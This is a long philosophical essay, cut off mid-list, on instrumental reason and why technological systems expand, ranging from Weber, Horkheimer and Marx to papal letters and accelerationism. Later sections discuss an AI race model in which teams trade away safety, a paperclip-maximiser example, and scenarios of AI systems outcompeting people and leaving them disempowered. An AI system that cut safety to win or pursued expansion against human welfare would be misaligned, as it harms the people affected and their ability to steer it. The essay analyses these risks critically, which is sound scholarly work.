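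Directors could expand a power company for either kind of reason. They are acting goal-rationally if they would stop building when the forecasts turned bad, and from a value if they would build regardless because they believe a great city ought to have a great power station.

Weber also described how people can lose the idea of having enough. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05), a farm worker mows 2½ acres a day at 1 mark an acre, and so earns 2½ marks. His employer raises the rate to 1.25 marks, hoping for more work. The man could now mow 3 acres and earn 3.75 marks, but he mows 2, collects his usual 2½ marks, and stops. Weber thought that modern capitalism needed people who would keep working after they had earned enough. The Puritans had done so because they believed that God had called them to their work. Their descendants lost the belief but still had to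 work in the same way, and moneymaking, once a way of meeting needs, became the purpose of life.

In his lecture "Science as a Vocation", Weber said that a scientist can show people how to reach an end, what they will have to give up for it and what else it commits them to. But whether to want that end is a choice between ultimate values, which he thought science could not settle.

### Horkheimer's argument

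Horkheimer directed the Institute for Social Research, the centre of the Frankfurt School. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer* reports that Columbia University offered the institute a building in 1934 and that he moved to the Los Angeles area in 1941. He wrote *Eclipse of Reason* in exile and used the Nazi state as his example of a society that was both efficient and mad.

His argument begins with what he calls objective reason. Plato, Aristotle, the medieval scholastics and the German idealists held that reason exists in the world as well as in people's minds. In their view, the world has an order in which human beings have a place, and a life is reasonable to the degree that it fits that order. Working out the means to an end was only a minor part of reason. A philosopher could also claim to know that a miser was mistaken about the purpose of money.

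The meaning of reason then narrowed. Critical thinkers used reason to discredit superstition, and later critics used it to attack the idea that the world contains purposes. In an earlier essay, *End of Reason*, Horkheimer notes that John Locke had listed several meanings of the word, including the discovery of truths, the drawing of conclusions and the "final cause", or purpose. Modern thinkers dropped only the final cause. Reason became the ability to calculate probabilities and to fit the right means to a given end, which is as useful in war as in business. Horkheimer calls this subjective reason.

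If reason can only work out means, ends become preferences. Two aims can be compared only if both serve some further aim. Suppose a town can fund either a power plant or a hospital. If the councillors want both for the sake of health, doctors and engineers can work out which will save more lives. But if someone asks whether health matters more than industrial output, there is no further aim to appeal to, and reasoning cannot settle the question. Justice and happiness keep their prestige, but Horkheimer writes that calling justice better in itself than injustice sounds as meaningless as calling red more beautiful than blue. He quotes Bertrand Russell, whose inconsistency he admired. Russell could find nothing in ethical judgements that corresponds to truth, but he still insisted on seeing horrible things as horrible.

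In a footnote, he criticises Weber for not conceiving of any rationality that could tell one end from another, and says that Weber's pessimism was itself a step towards giving up the attempt.

People still have to make decisions, and in the last step of his argument Horkheimer says that the only criterion left is reason's "operational value", its role in the domination of people and nature. This criterion prevails because people depend on the system. Horkheimer writes elsewhere in the book that individuals now preserve themselves by adjusting to whatever the system requires for its own preservation. An engineer may doubt that the town needs another plant, but she needs her salary, which depends on the company, which has borrowed on the expectation of growth. It is reasonable for her, the lender and the mayor to support the plant, so it gets built although nobody has judged it to be good.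 Private scepticism doesn't prevent this. Horkheimer calls well-informed cynicism just another way of conforming, and an engineer who jokes about the company's slogans still helps build the plant.

This last step would make welfare a mere condition of growth, and it is the weakest. If reason does not rank ends, it doesn't follow that usefulness to the system will. People might still prefer quiet Sundays, or warm houses and a small company, to growth. Horkheimer also needs to show that everyone's livelihood depends on expansion, which is a claim about wages and debts, not about the nature of reason.

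A similar gap appears in his account of nature. Rollins College's *Max Horkheimer, "The Revolt of Nature"*, a page of notes on a later chapter, quotes his remark that the exploitation of nature has "no aim set by reason, and therefore no limit". Weber's mower is a counterexample, because he wanted only 2½ marks a day but had never reasoned his way to that figure. Conversely, a philosopher might conclude by reasoning that we should make as many people as possible as happy as possible, and that aim has no limit.

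The older kind of reason also had a poor record of protecting human welfare. Aristotle argued from the natural order of things that some people are slaves by nature. Horkheimer partly concedes the point when he says that reason has never really directed social reality. He thinks people have lost a standard by which they could judge the powerful. For example, he says that if powerful economic groups find it useful to replace democracy with a dictatorship, the only objection based on subjective reason is that the plan might fail.

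### What Adorno and Marcuse added

*Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which Horkheimer wrote with Theodor Adorno during the war, adds that people who set out to control nature have to control themselves as well. Horkheimer and Adorno's emblem for this is Odysseus, who has himself tied to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and stops his rowers' ears with wax so that they will keep rowing. He gets home, but only by making himself unable to act on what he most wants, and the rowers never hear the song.

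This deepens the account of domination but weakens the account of reason's decline. If reason was already an instrument in Homer, there was hardly a time when it judged ends, and Horkheimer cannot easily say when the decline began. The two men did not intend to reject reason altogether. The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998) quotes their stated aim of preparing "a positive conception of enlightenment". In *Reason Against Itself*, Horkheimer holds that reason can recover only if it can explain how it became a mere instrument of self-preservation.

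They also thought that thinking was becoming an automatic process that a machine could take over. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, applies this idea to OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 of a proof about the equations of fluid flow. Some ten thousand software agents produced the proof in 88 hours, a program certified it, and as far as Gamburd could tell, no human had read all 166 pages. He does not object to machines that check proofs, but he worries that the agents' training rewards only a proof that passes the check, whereas mathematicians used to prove theorems partly to understand why they are true. This is a real case of a measure replacing part of a purpose, but it is weaker evidence that anyone has lost the ability to judge purposes, since mathematicians noticed at once and are arguing about it.

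Herbert Marcuse, who had worked at the institute, examined the preferences that instrumental reason treats as given. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he argued that advanced industrial society produces the wants it satisfies. People, he wrote, find their souls in their cars, hi-fi sets and kitchen equipment. Winner later described how companies stir up demand, but the problem Marcuse described is harder to detect because the satisfaction is genuine. Critics who tell satisfied people that their needs are false seem rude to them, and have no existing complaint to build on.

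The difficulty is who decides which needs are false. Marcuse answered that individuals must decide for themselves, but only when they are free enough to give their own answer. Until then somebody else has to judge whether they are free enough, and under his theory that person has a good deal of power.

### Did reason ever judge ends?

This view assumes that reason could once judge ends, which David Hume had denied two centuries earlier. *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (Hubin, 2001) quotes a passage from the *Treatise of Human Nature* in which Hume allows only two senses in which a passion can be unreasonable. The passion may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or we may misjudge causes and effects and so choose means that will not achieve the end. A director who wants a plant to meet imaginary demand makes the first mistake, and one who dams a dry river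 makes the second. A director who knows all the facts and simply wants the biggest plant in the country makes neither mistake.

On this account, Plato mistook his preferences for discoveries, and subjective reason is all that reason ever was. Philosophers therefore lost only an illusion when they stopped claiming that reason could judge ends.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* points out that if instrumental rationality is the whole of practical rationality, a person who refuses to act morally need not be irrational. This sounds alarming, but Hume did not think that people care only about themselves. Someone who pities the victims of a dictatorship has an objection to it even if she would profit from it. Horkheimer overlooks this because he says that subjective reason, when it considers ends at all, counts them as reasonable if they serve self-preservation.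 That doctrine is separate from the principle that we should take the means to our ends, which a woman who gives her fortune to the town hospital can follow as well as a miser can. As Korsgaard (1999) explains in *The Myth of Egoism*, the principle does not specify what our ends should be, so it does not require us to put our own interests first.

In *Care at the Edge of Automation*, the philosopher B. Scot Rousse (2025) restates Horkheimer's complaint for the age of AI. He says that we treat instrumental rationality as the highest human excellence and forget to ask "For the sake of what?" He calls Bostrom's paperclip machine a monster of instrumental rationality and a mirror of our own time. A follower of Hume would agree that the machine is dreadful but deny that its reasoning is at fault. The Humean would say that it has a bad end, or at least one we hate, and that our hatred is reason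 enough to switch it off.

The best reply to Hume is that reason cannot guide our choice of means if that is all it does. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Korsgaard asks why anybody ought to take the means to her ends. Most philosophers had treated this as obvious and argued only about whether reason requires anything more. If a patient wants to keep her teeth but doesn't go to the dentist, we would say that she ought to have gone. But if a person's end is whatever she wants most, and her actions show what that is, then this patient most wanted to stay at home, and she took the means to that end. By the same reasoning, nobody ever fails to pursue her ends except through ignorance, and a principle that nobody can violate doesn't guide anyone. On this view, Korsgaard argues, "you ought to see a dentist" is only a prediction of what the patient would do if she understood her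 situation.

Her absence is a failure only if her end keeps some authority over her even while she is reluctant. Korsgaard concludes that reason can require us to take the means to our ends only if it also requires us to have certain ends, and she traces both requirements to the agent's autonomy, or capacity to govern herself. If she is right, the idea of a purely instrumental reasoner, which Hume describes and Horkheimer deplores, is incoherent. A planner who says he only finds the means and leaves the ends to others already assumes that somebody had good reason to set those ends.

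Hubin accepts part of this. A norm that never requires anything would be like the king in *The Little Prince*, who orders the sun to set when it would set anyway. But he attributes this problem to the theory that preference is simply choice, which Hume's followers need not hold. The patient may value her teeth even while fear keeps her at home, and then her choice can be criticised under the norm.

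He also shows that choices alone reveal little. Arnold pays a dollar to sit in a hot tub, another for the sauna, another for the pool, and a fourth to return to the hot tub. Judged only by his choices, he has paid three dollars to end up where he began, but he has had a pleasant evening. The same caution applies to the town. If we define what households want by what they buy, then they want whatever the electricity company has managed to sell them, and the company cannot fail to serve them.

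A Humean can explain how reasons pass from ends to means, but Korsgaard's deeper question is where the reasons for the ends come from. Hubin thinks that demanding such a source misunderstands the theory's purpose. Finlay (2023), in *Against All Reason?*, goes further and doubts that any norm independent of our desires requires us to take the means. Korsgaard's own view also faces a difficulty. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, points out that people can be clever in pursuing ends they do not endorse. An engineer who thinks a new plant is a mistake may still plan it with great skill, and if she forgot the cooling water we would call her muddled, whether or not the plant was worth building.

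Neither Korsgaard's view nor Hume's fully supports Horkheimer's. If Korsgaard is right, reason never shrank to an instrument, because it cannot work only as an instrument, and people have merely stopped noticing the judgements about ends that they rely on. If Hume is right, reason lost nothing, but a society can still get worse at examining what it wants. Even on Hume's view, a town meeting can find out that a desire rests on a false forecast, or that the townspeople want two incompatible things. Historians would have to establish whether such meetings have become rarer or less effective, whichever view of reason is right.

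### Habermas on system and lifeworld

Jürgen Habermas, who had been Adorno's assistant, thought his teachers' argument undermined itself. If all reason is an instrument of domination, then so is the reasoning in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, and nobody has grounds to accept it. He thought they had looked for reason in the wrong place because they pictured it as one mind facing a world of objects.

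When two neighbours argue about whether the plant should go ahead, each claims that what she says is true, that what she proposes is right, and that she means it. The other can ask her to back up any of these claims. Habermas called this communicative action, which differs from handling objects. It gives people a way to judge ends without Plato's cosmic order. A Humean can object that the neighbours' agreement shows only that their desires have converged. Habermas would answer that it matters how they converged, since an agreement reached through a threat or a lie does not count.

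*The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) builds an account of modern society on this. The lifeworld is the background of shared meanings and habits that people draw on when they try to understand one another, at home, among friends or in public debate. The system consists of the economy and the state administration, where money and official power coordinate what people do without requiring them to agree. Habermas doesn't regret that the two separated, since nobody could run a power grid or buy bread if every transaction needed a discussion of what was fair.

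Habermas used the phrase "colonisation of the lifeworld" to describe money and official power taking over matters that people can settle only by understanding one another. In his account, the economy keeps running into crises, and the state softens them by compensating people as consumers and as clients of public services. To do so, officials must translate people's lives into terms they can process. They turn a claimant's trouble into a set of legal conditions and pay her if she meets them. The payment often helps, but she no longer has anyone to discuss what went wrong with.

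People can stop debating ends during a dispute over a power station. Residents begin by arguing that the plant is too big. The company offers them a yearly payment for every decibel above a threshold, and the two sides then argue about the decibels. The company now treats the residents' welfare as a cost to keep within bounds. The residents may even be better off, which makes the arrangement hard to resist. But the two sides have stopped discussing what the plant is for without having settled the question.

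Habermas therefore explains how welfare could become a constraint without a general decay of reason, and he says where to look for this change. But he separates the two spheres too sharply. Nancy Fraser pointed out in the 1980s that families also run on money and power, for example when a wife does the unpaid work and depends on her husband's wage. A payment from outside the family can free her from an arrangement she never agreed to. So we can't assume that money always does harm when it enters an area of life where people used to settle matters by talking.

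### Feenberg on design

Habermas had also argued, against Marcuse, that it makes no sense to hope for a different kind of technology. He thought that technology belongs to purposive action as such, and that we should confine it to its proper sphere. The American philosopher Andrew Feenberg, a student of Marcuse, replied that this leaves engineering to the engineers and lets everyone else discuss only where technology's limits should be.

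Feenberg's answer, in *Questioning Technology* (1999) and other books, starts from the point that technical considerations alone do not determine a single design, as the history of the bicycle illustrates. The design that wins reflects the interests of those who had a say, and it then becomes fixed in standards and textbook rules that look purely technical. He calls such a set of rules a technical code.

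His best example is the steamboat boiler. In the first half of the nineteenth century, boiler explosions on American riverboats killed thousands of people. Owners said that safer boilers cost too much, and passengers kept buying tickets. Congress imposed effective safety rules in 1852, and accidents declined. Engineers eventually came to see thicker walls and safety valves as basic requirements of a good boiler rather than a concession to the public.

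Safety began as a condition that owners met grudgingly, but it became part of what engineers were trying to achieve. A constraint on a system can therefore become one of its objectives, which is the reverse of the change that critics fear.

Users can reopen a design as well. The French telephone authority distributed Minitel terminals in the 1980s so that people could look up numbers and other information. Some users worked out how to send each other messages, and soon a large part of the traffic was conversation, much of it erotic. Nobody at the ministry had planned that. (The authority earned money from every minute, which may explain its tolerance.)

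Feenberg's cases show that people can change an established design when they have the means to do so. The users could adapt their terminals, and the passengers had a Congress willing to overrule the owners. A household, however, cannot adapt a power station. Democratic choice also does not guarantee that welfare comes first. A majority may vote for a bigger plant and cheaper electricity even though families downwind will have to breathe the smoke.

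### The technocratic paradigm in two encyclicals

The Catholic Church has its own version of the view, which Pope Francis set out in *Laudato si'* (2015), an encyclical on the environment. He criticised what he called the technocratic paradigm, in which a person uses rational procedures to gain control of things, as though they were formless and entirely open to manipulation. People had always intervened in nature, he wrote, but they used to work with what it offered, and now they try to extract everything they can. He thought this made it easy to believe in unlimited growth. Unlike Ellul in his darker passages, Francis insisted that people are free to limit and direct technology, and he gave the example of small producers who adopt less polluting methods.

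His successor, Leo XIV (2026), takes this up in *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter on artificial intelligence. He summarises the paradigm as the tendency to let efficiency, control and profit alone shape decisions. Technology then becomes the standard for judging everything else, and people become cogs in a system driven towards ever greater efficiency. He warns of "having more" without "being more", where means increase but humanity does not. He also thinks that checking growth is part of health. One species in an ecosystem can expand at the expense of the others, and one human faculty can do the same when people make it the measure of everything. He argues that intelligence that refers only to itself loses its true purpose, which is to serve life and the person.

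This view is close to Horkheimer's, but Leo starts from a stronger position because he believes that the world has an order and that human beings have a purpose in it. However, much of his case will persuade only those who share that belief. Horkheimer had little patience with Catholic thinkers of the 1940s who wanted to revive medieval philosophy. He suspected that they recommended it because society needed something to believe in, and adopting a doctrine because it is useful still treats it as an instrument.

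Leo's practical demands rest less on theology. He asks for independent oversight, legal rules and sometimes slower adoption of AI, because technology grows faster than the institutions that should govern it. If those institutions fail, he expects the people who control data and computing power to present their own choices as inevitable. He thinks aligning AI with human values is not enough unless people can also openly discuss whose values these are. He wants to "disarm" AI, by which he means taking it out of the race for more powerful algorithms and denying that technical power confers a right to govern. He also says that social justice must shape the design of these systems from the outset, not just be protected after their release. Simon made the same distinction between a requirement that guides the search for a plan and one that only checks the result.

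Leo complicates the argument by calling technological progress "valuable in itself". He may mean only that it is good rather than evil. That reading fits his remark that new technologies can in themselves greatly serve human development, which makes their value instrumental. But he also tells developers that innovation can be a way of taking part in God's creation, which sounds like final value. If he does mean final value, he cannot object to people valuing technology for its own sake, because he does so too. He can object only that they rank it too high, as he does when he warns against making efficiency the ultimate measure or treating any single dimension of life as absolute.

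The town example shows how much depends on the ranking of ends. With the original technology, the board that gave each unit of capacity a final value of 6 left welfare 9 units below its maximum. If the final value is k instead, the board builds 5 + k/2 units and welfare falls k²/4 below the maximum. The loss grows with the square of k, so a small final value reduces welfare very little. With k at 1, the loss is only a quarter of a unit.

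Leo regards each person's dignity as inalienable, so no value of k could justify doing certain things to the family beside the plant. Within that limit, a director could agree with the whole encyclical and still think that k should be 4. Leo offers no figure, but he says that communities must not be passive recipients of decisions that others have made, so the family should have a say in k before the company draws up its plans.

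## The view that profit and competition drive expansion

On this view, technology does not drive its own growth. Systems grow because their owners need their investments to grow, or because anyone who stopped while others continued would fall behind. Suppose the family beside the plant persuades the directors that extra capacity is worth very little in itself. The directors may still keep building, because shareholders could replace them for earning too little or a rival could take their customers.

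### Marx's two circuits

Marx, in *Capital Volume One* (1867), distinguishes two ways of trading. A peasant sells a quarter of corn for £3 and buys clothes with the money, which Marx writes as C–M–C, for commodity, money, commodity. A merchant buys 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 in order to resell it for £110, which Marx writes as M–C–M.

The peasant ends up with something he can wear, so the exchange makes sense even if the corn and the clothes are worth the same. The merchant begins and ends with money, so his trade makes sense only if he ends with more. Otherwise, as Marx remarks, keeping the money would give the same result at less risk. Marx therefore rewrites the circuit as M–C–M′, where M′ is the original sum plus an increment. He calls the increment surplus-value and the money that goes through this circuit capital.

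The peasant stops when he has the clothes he needs, but the merchant has no such stopping point. His £110 is a limited sum, just as the £100 was, so he has as good a reason to increase it again as he had the first time. The money stops being capital if he spends it and earns nothing if he hoards it. Marx concludes that the circulation of money as capital is "an end in itself", in the ordinary sense rather than Kant's, and has no limits.

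He cites Aristotle in support, who held that an art practised as a means is limited by its goal, while an art practised as an end in itself has no limit. The general rule is doubtful, since people play chess for its own sake and stop after a game. Someone who wanted exactly £110 for its own sake would also stop on reaching it. The merchant's trade has no limit because he aims at an increase, and he can try to increase any sum he reaches.

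### Why an owner keeps going

Marx says that a man functions as a capitalist, or "capital personified", only in so far as his sole motive is to get more and more wealth. This is close to a definition, because a merchant who buys a cottage with his £110 is no longer acting as a capitalist with that money. It doesn't explain why more owners don't spend their money this way. Marx's explanation, later in the book, is that competition compels each capitalist to keep extending his capital to preserve it.

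Machinery shows how. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) explains that in Marx's theory a machine gives its first owner a market advantage, which disappears as the technology spreads. Suppose that a length of cloth takes 10 hours to make by hand and sells for the equivalent of 10 hours' labour. One mill buys a machine that cuts the time to 6 hours. It can charge 9, undercut every other mill and still gain 3. The other mills then buy the machine too, and the price falls towards 6. A mill that kept its hand looms now spends 10 hours on cloth that sells for 6. The first owner bought the machine to get ahead and the last bought it to survive. (Most economists reject the labour theory of value, but the example works just as well with costs in money.)

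Competition also pushes owners to reinvest their profits. An owner who starts with £100 and reinvests a 10 per cent profit each round has about £214 after eight rounds. An owner who spends each £10 profit on his family still has £100, but he may be unable to afford the machines that his rivals now use. He therefore has reason to act as if he wants unlimited wealth, even if he would rather spend the money on his family. If he sells the business, the buyer will face the same choice.

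Marx sometimes goes further, calling value the "active factor" in the process and saying that it expands automatically. Read literally, this would give capital an end of its own, even though capital as a whole, unlike a company, has no board that could form a judgement. The explanation from competition does not need this claim, because every step in it is an action by an owner or a buyer.

Marx's circuit is also limited as an account of technology because its objective is money. An owner will close a plant that loses money and will choose home insulation over a new plant if insulation pays better. The circuit may also serve somebody's needs. For example, a teacher saves part of her wages, her pension fund buys shares in the electricity company, and at seventy she spends the proceeds on food. The fund's M–C–M′ is then one stage in a longer C–M–C. The company's directors feel the same pressure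 for returns, but the arrangement as a whole is not an end in itself.

### Rivals who would both rather stop

Competition can produce expansion even when nobody wants to accumulate anything. Two developers, Ash and Birch, each have to decide whether to build a large new system. The table shows how good each outcome is for them by their own standards, with Ash's figure first.

| | Birch restrains | Birch builds |
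|---|---|---|
| Ash restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Ash builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Birch holds back, Ash gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If Birch builds, Ash gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. Either way, Ash does better by building, and the same is true for Birch. So both build and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which the podcast Clearer Thinking explains with two prisoners who each do better by informing on the other, whatever the other does.

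Ash and Birch need not be greedy. They could be charities, each convinced that people will be safer if it controls the system. An observer who saw both building at every opportunity might think they valued expansion for its own sake. To find out, we would ask whether each would keep building if it were certain the other would stop.

Whether the developers expect to meet again also matters. Suppose that after each round there is a probability p of another, and that each developer restrains until the other builds, then builds in every later round. Continued restraint is worth 3/(1 − p) in total. Building now brings 4 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + p/(1 − p). Restraint is at least as good whenever p is one third or more. Two neighbouring electricity companies that expect to deal with each other for decades could easily keep to this arrangement. But if the first to build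 wins for good, the loser never gets a chance to retaliate, and p is close to zero.

### A race to be first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, n teams compete to build the first true AI, which is assumed to be very powerful. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

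Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth se to it, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and its victory is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. No team has a reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost, which gives

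s = µ/(en),

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose s = 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 1/2. Five teams choose 1/5, and the risk is 4/5.

Better information makes the race more dangerous. If the two teams know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 1/2 to 2/3, because a leader with a rival close behind has more reason to skimp on safety. Reducing enmity lowers the risk, and when e is 1/2, two teams that don't know their own or each other's capabilities choose full safety.

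Every team in the model joins the race, so the results concern how carefully teams build, not whether they build. The most alarming figures also depend on enmity being close to 1. A disaster that killed the winning team would presumably be much worse for its members than losing, so teams that understood this would take more care. The model is therefore most worrying where rivals hate each other or do not believe in the danger.

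### Values that do not help anyone compete

The blogger Scott Alexander (2014) argued more generally in *Meditations on Moloch* that when people compete for some X, sooner or later somebody can get more X by sacrificing another value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the rest copy them or die out. In one of his examples, families compete for houses near good schools. If every family sends a second parent out to work to outbid the others, they end up in the same houses at a higher price, with less time for their children.

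Alexander took the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. *Meditations on meditations on Moloch*, a commentary on the essay, explains that nobody thinks a demon is to blame. Imagining the system as an agent helps readers see how unlike an agent it is. Nobody chose the families' loss, just as no household chose to double the demand for electricity.

If the principle held without exception, welfare would survive only where it helped somebody compete. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish behaviour, and that things look much better if people are only 95 per cent selfish. Suppose that, in the table, Ash gives Birch's payoff a twentieth of the weight of its own. Mutual restraint is then worth 3.15 to Ash, which is still less than the 4 it would get by building alone. Ash would prefer restraint only if it gave Birch's payoff more than a third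 of the weight of its own. But if building alone brought only 3.1, a weight of a twentieth would be enough. So a little goodwill can hold back competition for small advantages, but probably not a race in which the winner gets nearly everything.

### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served people partly because people steer them deliberately, as voters, strikers and customers, but more because institutions have depended on them. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of national output for over a century. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate, so even an autocrat has to keep enough of them content. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive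 to them.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this dependence by replacing people's labour and judgement. Suppose a government cares only about revenue, and a school programme that costs 2 units increases revenue from the tax on wages by a tenth. If that tax brings in 30, the programme yields 3 and the government funds it. If machines do most of the work and the tax brings in only 5, the programme yields 0.5 and the government cancels it. The figures are invented, but people could lose protection in this way without any change in the government's motives, once raising revenue no longer depends on their welfare.

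Competition explains why nobody would stop this expansion. Companies that keep strict human oversight lose to companies that decide faster, and governments fear falling behind other governments. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Allan Dafoe, who argued that economic and military competition constrains what happens on a large scale, even though everyone is free to act otherwise for a while. In their milder scenario, people stay rich while most economic activity goes into computing infrastructure and calculations that have nothing to do with human needs. In the harsher one, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy. A state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend entirely on a state that no longer needed them.

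### Replies to *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that income from capital would still go to its human owners. This would concentrate power in a few people and leave the rest with little, but it would not disempower everyone. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and they would face the same dilemma repeatedly, so their leaders could learn to cooperate. The author guesses that all humans losing power even though AI systems do what people intend is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

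The reply is a good answer to the claim that all humans would lose power, but it is less reassuring for people who own no capital, because a few dozen owners could treat those people's welfare as a constraint as easily as machines could. Ownership can also become nominal. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but he has very little say in how it is spent. *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* argues that readers often follow the economic argument but avoid its implications for states and culture. The implications for states matter here because the owners' income depends on property rights that a state has to enforce.

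Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario is technologically deterministic and includes only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and resist, perhaps well before the technology arrives. The charge of determinism is not quite fair, because Kulveit and colleagues attribute the change more to competition than to technology. But leaving out resistance is a serious gap, because people have the most bargaining power while employers and armies still need them, and they may use it in time.

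*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives and the rules. A town may depend completely on its electricity company, for example, but still be able to revoke the franchise. We should therefore worry less about how much people delegate than about whether they can take those decisions back. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales writes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

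In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of power might even be good. Aristocrats lost power as a class during the Industrial Revolution, but they did not necessarily live worse as individuals, and most other people gained. Barnett is right that power and welfare are different, but the aristocrats still had their land, and somebody without property would need more than property rights to protect them.

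### Does the explanation fit?

Competition has often served people well. When the mills in the earlier example all adopted the machine, the price of cloth fell from 10 to 6, and buyers received the gain even though no owner had wanted that. By the gain test, such an industry does much better than a board that uses every improvement to expand. Competition preserves whatever customers can recognise and will pay for. It does nothing for a family downwind of the mill that buys no cloth, or for people without money. Alexander's principle is therefore too broad, but it holds for values that neither buyers nor the law will enforce.

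A company can also expand without rivals. The town's electricity company has a monopoly. Suppose its regulator lets it earn 8 per cent on its plant while it can borrow at 5 per cent. Each additional £100 million of plant brings the owners £3 million a year, whether or not the town needs the plant. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described this incentive in 1962. Profit alone explains this growth, and the regulator could remove the incentive by allowing a lower return.

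Planned economies are harder for this view to explain. Ellul thought that socialist states were as subject to technique as capitalist ones. The Soviet Union abolished private capital, so no owner there was investing for profit, yet it built steelworks and dams on an enormous scale. Its planners kept diverting rivers to irrigate cotton while the Aral Sea dried up. Rivalry between states explains part of this. In 1931 Stalin told industrial managers that the country was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten years or be crushed. But rivalry explains the steelworks better than the cotton. The Hungarian economist János Kornai thought that managers of socialist firms had their own drive to expand, and could act on it because the state covered their losses. His explanation is closer to Winner's than to Marx's.

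Japan had few rivals under the Tokugawa shoguns. From the 1630s it was at peace and almost closed to foreigners, and its gunsmiths made few improvements for two centuries. After American warships arrived in 1853, its rulers rearmed within a generation. Historians disagree about how far the Japanese had given up guns, but rivalry explains the timing much better than the idea that technique advances by itself.

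### Which remedies follow

If profit and rivalry drive expansion, people can slow it by changing the payoffs. In the table, building always brings a developer 1 more than restraint. A charge on building of slightly more than 1 would make restraint the better choice whatever the other developer did, so neither would have to pay it. If technique followed its own course, a charge would achieve little, and people would have to give up whole classes of methods or stop putting efficiency first.

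On this view, one developer's good intentions also achieve little. If Ash holds back alone, it gets 0 and Birch builds anyway, which is why an AI company might pause only if its rivals do. Rules therefore have to cover everyone who could build. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that did not join. Every country eventually joined, and manufacturers phased out products they had sold for decades. But those manufacturers had substitutes to sell, and a developer who hopes to win a race for power may not accept one.

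Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology, merging teams and favouring research in which skimping on safety brings little advantage. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, and AI delegates that would represent people's interests. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more reason companies have to evade it.

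Some of Marx's followers expect all such measures to fail. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) cites Jacques Camatte's 1973 warning that capital has become independent of human will, so that no intervention can work unless it changes the logic of accumulation. Owners lobby against rules that cost them money, and they often win. But a regulator who lowers a monopoly's allowed return removes a reason to build without ending private ownership. The Soviet Union abolished private ownership, yet its technological systems kept expanding. Anyone who wants to end expansion by changing who owns the system also has to deal with foreign rivals and the managers who will run it.

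The remedies can also conflict. If Ash and Birch merge, they no longer have to expand to keep up with each other and can choose restraint. But their customers then have no other supplier, and a regulator who allowed the merged company too high a return would give it a new reason to build.

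## The view that expansion is worth pursuing for its own sake

Some writers think the expansion of technological systems is good whatever it does for people. Marx, Ellul and Horkheimer gave different reasons for that expansion, but none of them held this view. Winner (2002) observed in *Are Humans Obsolete?* that mainstream writers on science from the seventeenth century to the end of the twentieth assumed humanity would benefit from progress. Descartes, for example, thought it would be a sin to conceal discoveries that could serve the general good of mankind. By the time Winner wrote, some authors no longer treated humanity as the beneficiary. The roboticist Hans Moravec had looked forward to intelligent machines that would take over from people, and called them our "mind children".

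The affirmative view has a strong version and a moderate one. Supporters of the strong version would welcome the growth of technology or intelligence beyond human purposes. Moderates think growth is the most reliable route to human welfare. The two groups share some slogans and heroes but would disagree about a future in which machines multiplied while people went hungry.

### Capital as a growing intelligence

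The British philosopher Nick Land has defended the strong version of this view since the 1990s. His position is a form of accelerationism, which Mackay and Avanessian, in *#ACCELERATE#*, define as the insistence that radicals should speed up capitalism's uprooting tendencies instead of protesting or waiting for capitalism to collapse. Left-wing accelerationists hope to use the resulting technology for better ends, while Land approves of the process even if people lose control of it.

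In *Teleoplexy*, an essay that Urbanomic published in 2014, Land starts from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's idea of roundabout production. A fisherman who spends a week making a net catches less that week and more in every week afterwards. Capital accumulates when people keep diverting resources in this way from consumption to better equipment. Land thinks that markets and technology now drive each other so strongly that the difference between them is only formal. According to *Nick Land`s Teleoplexia and Capital*, a commentary on the essay, he equates the intensity of this process with machine intelligence, and looks for its economic measure in productivity, competitiveness and the value of capital. His argument has roughly these steps:

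1. Capital grows by diverting resources from consumption into better means of production.
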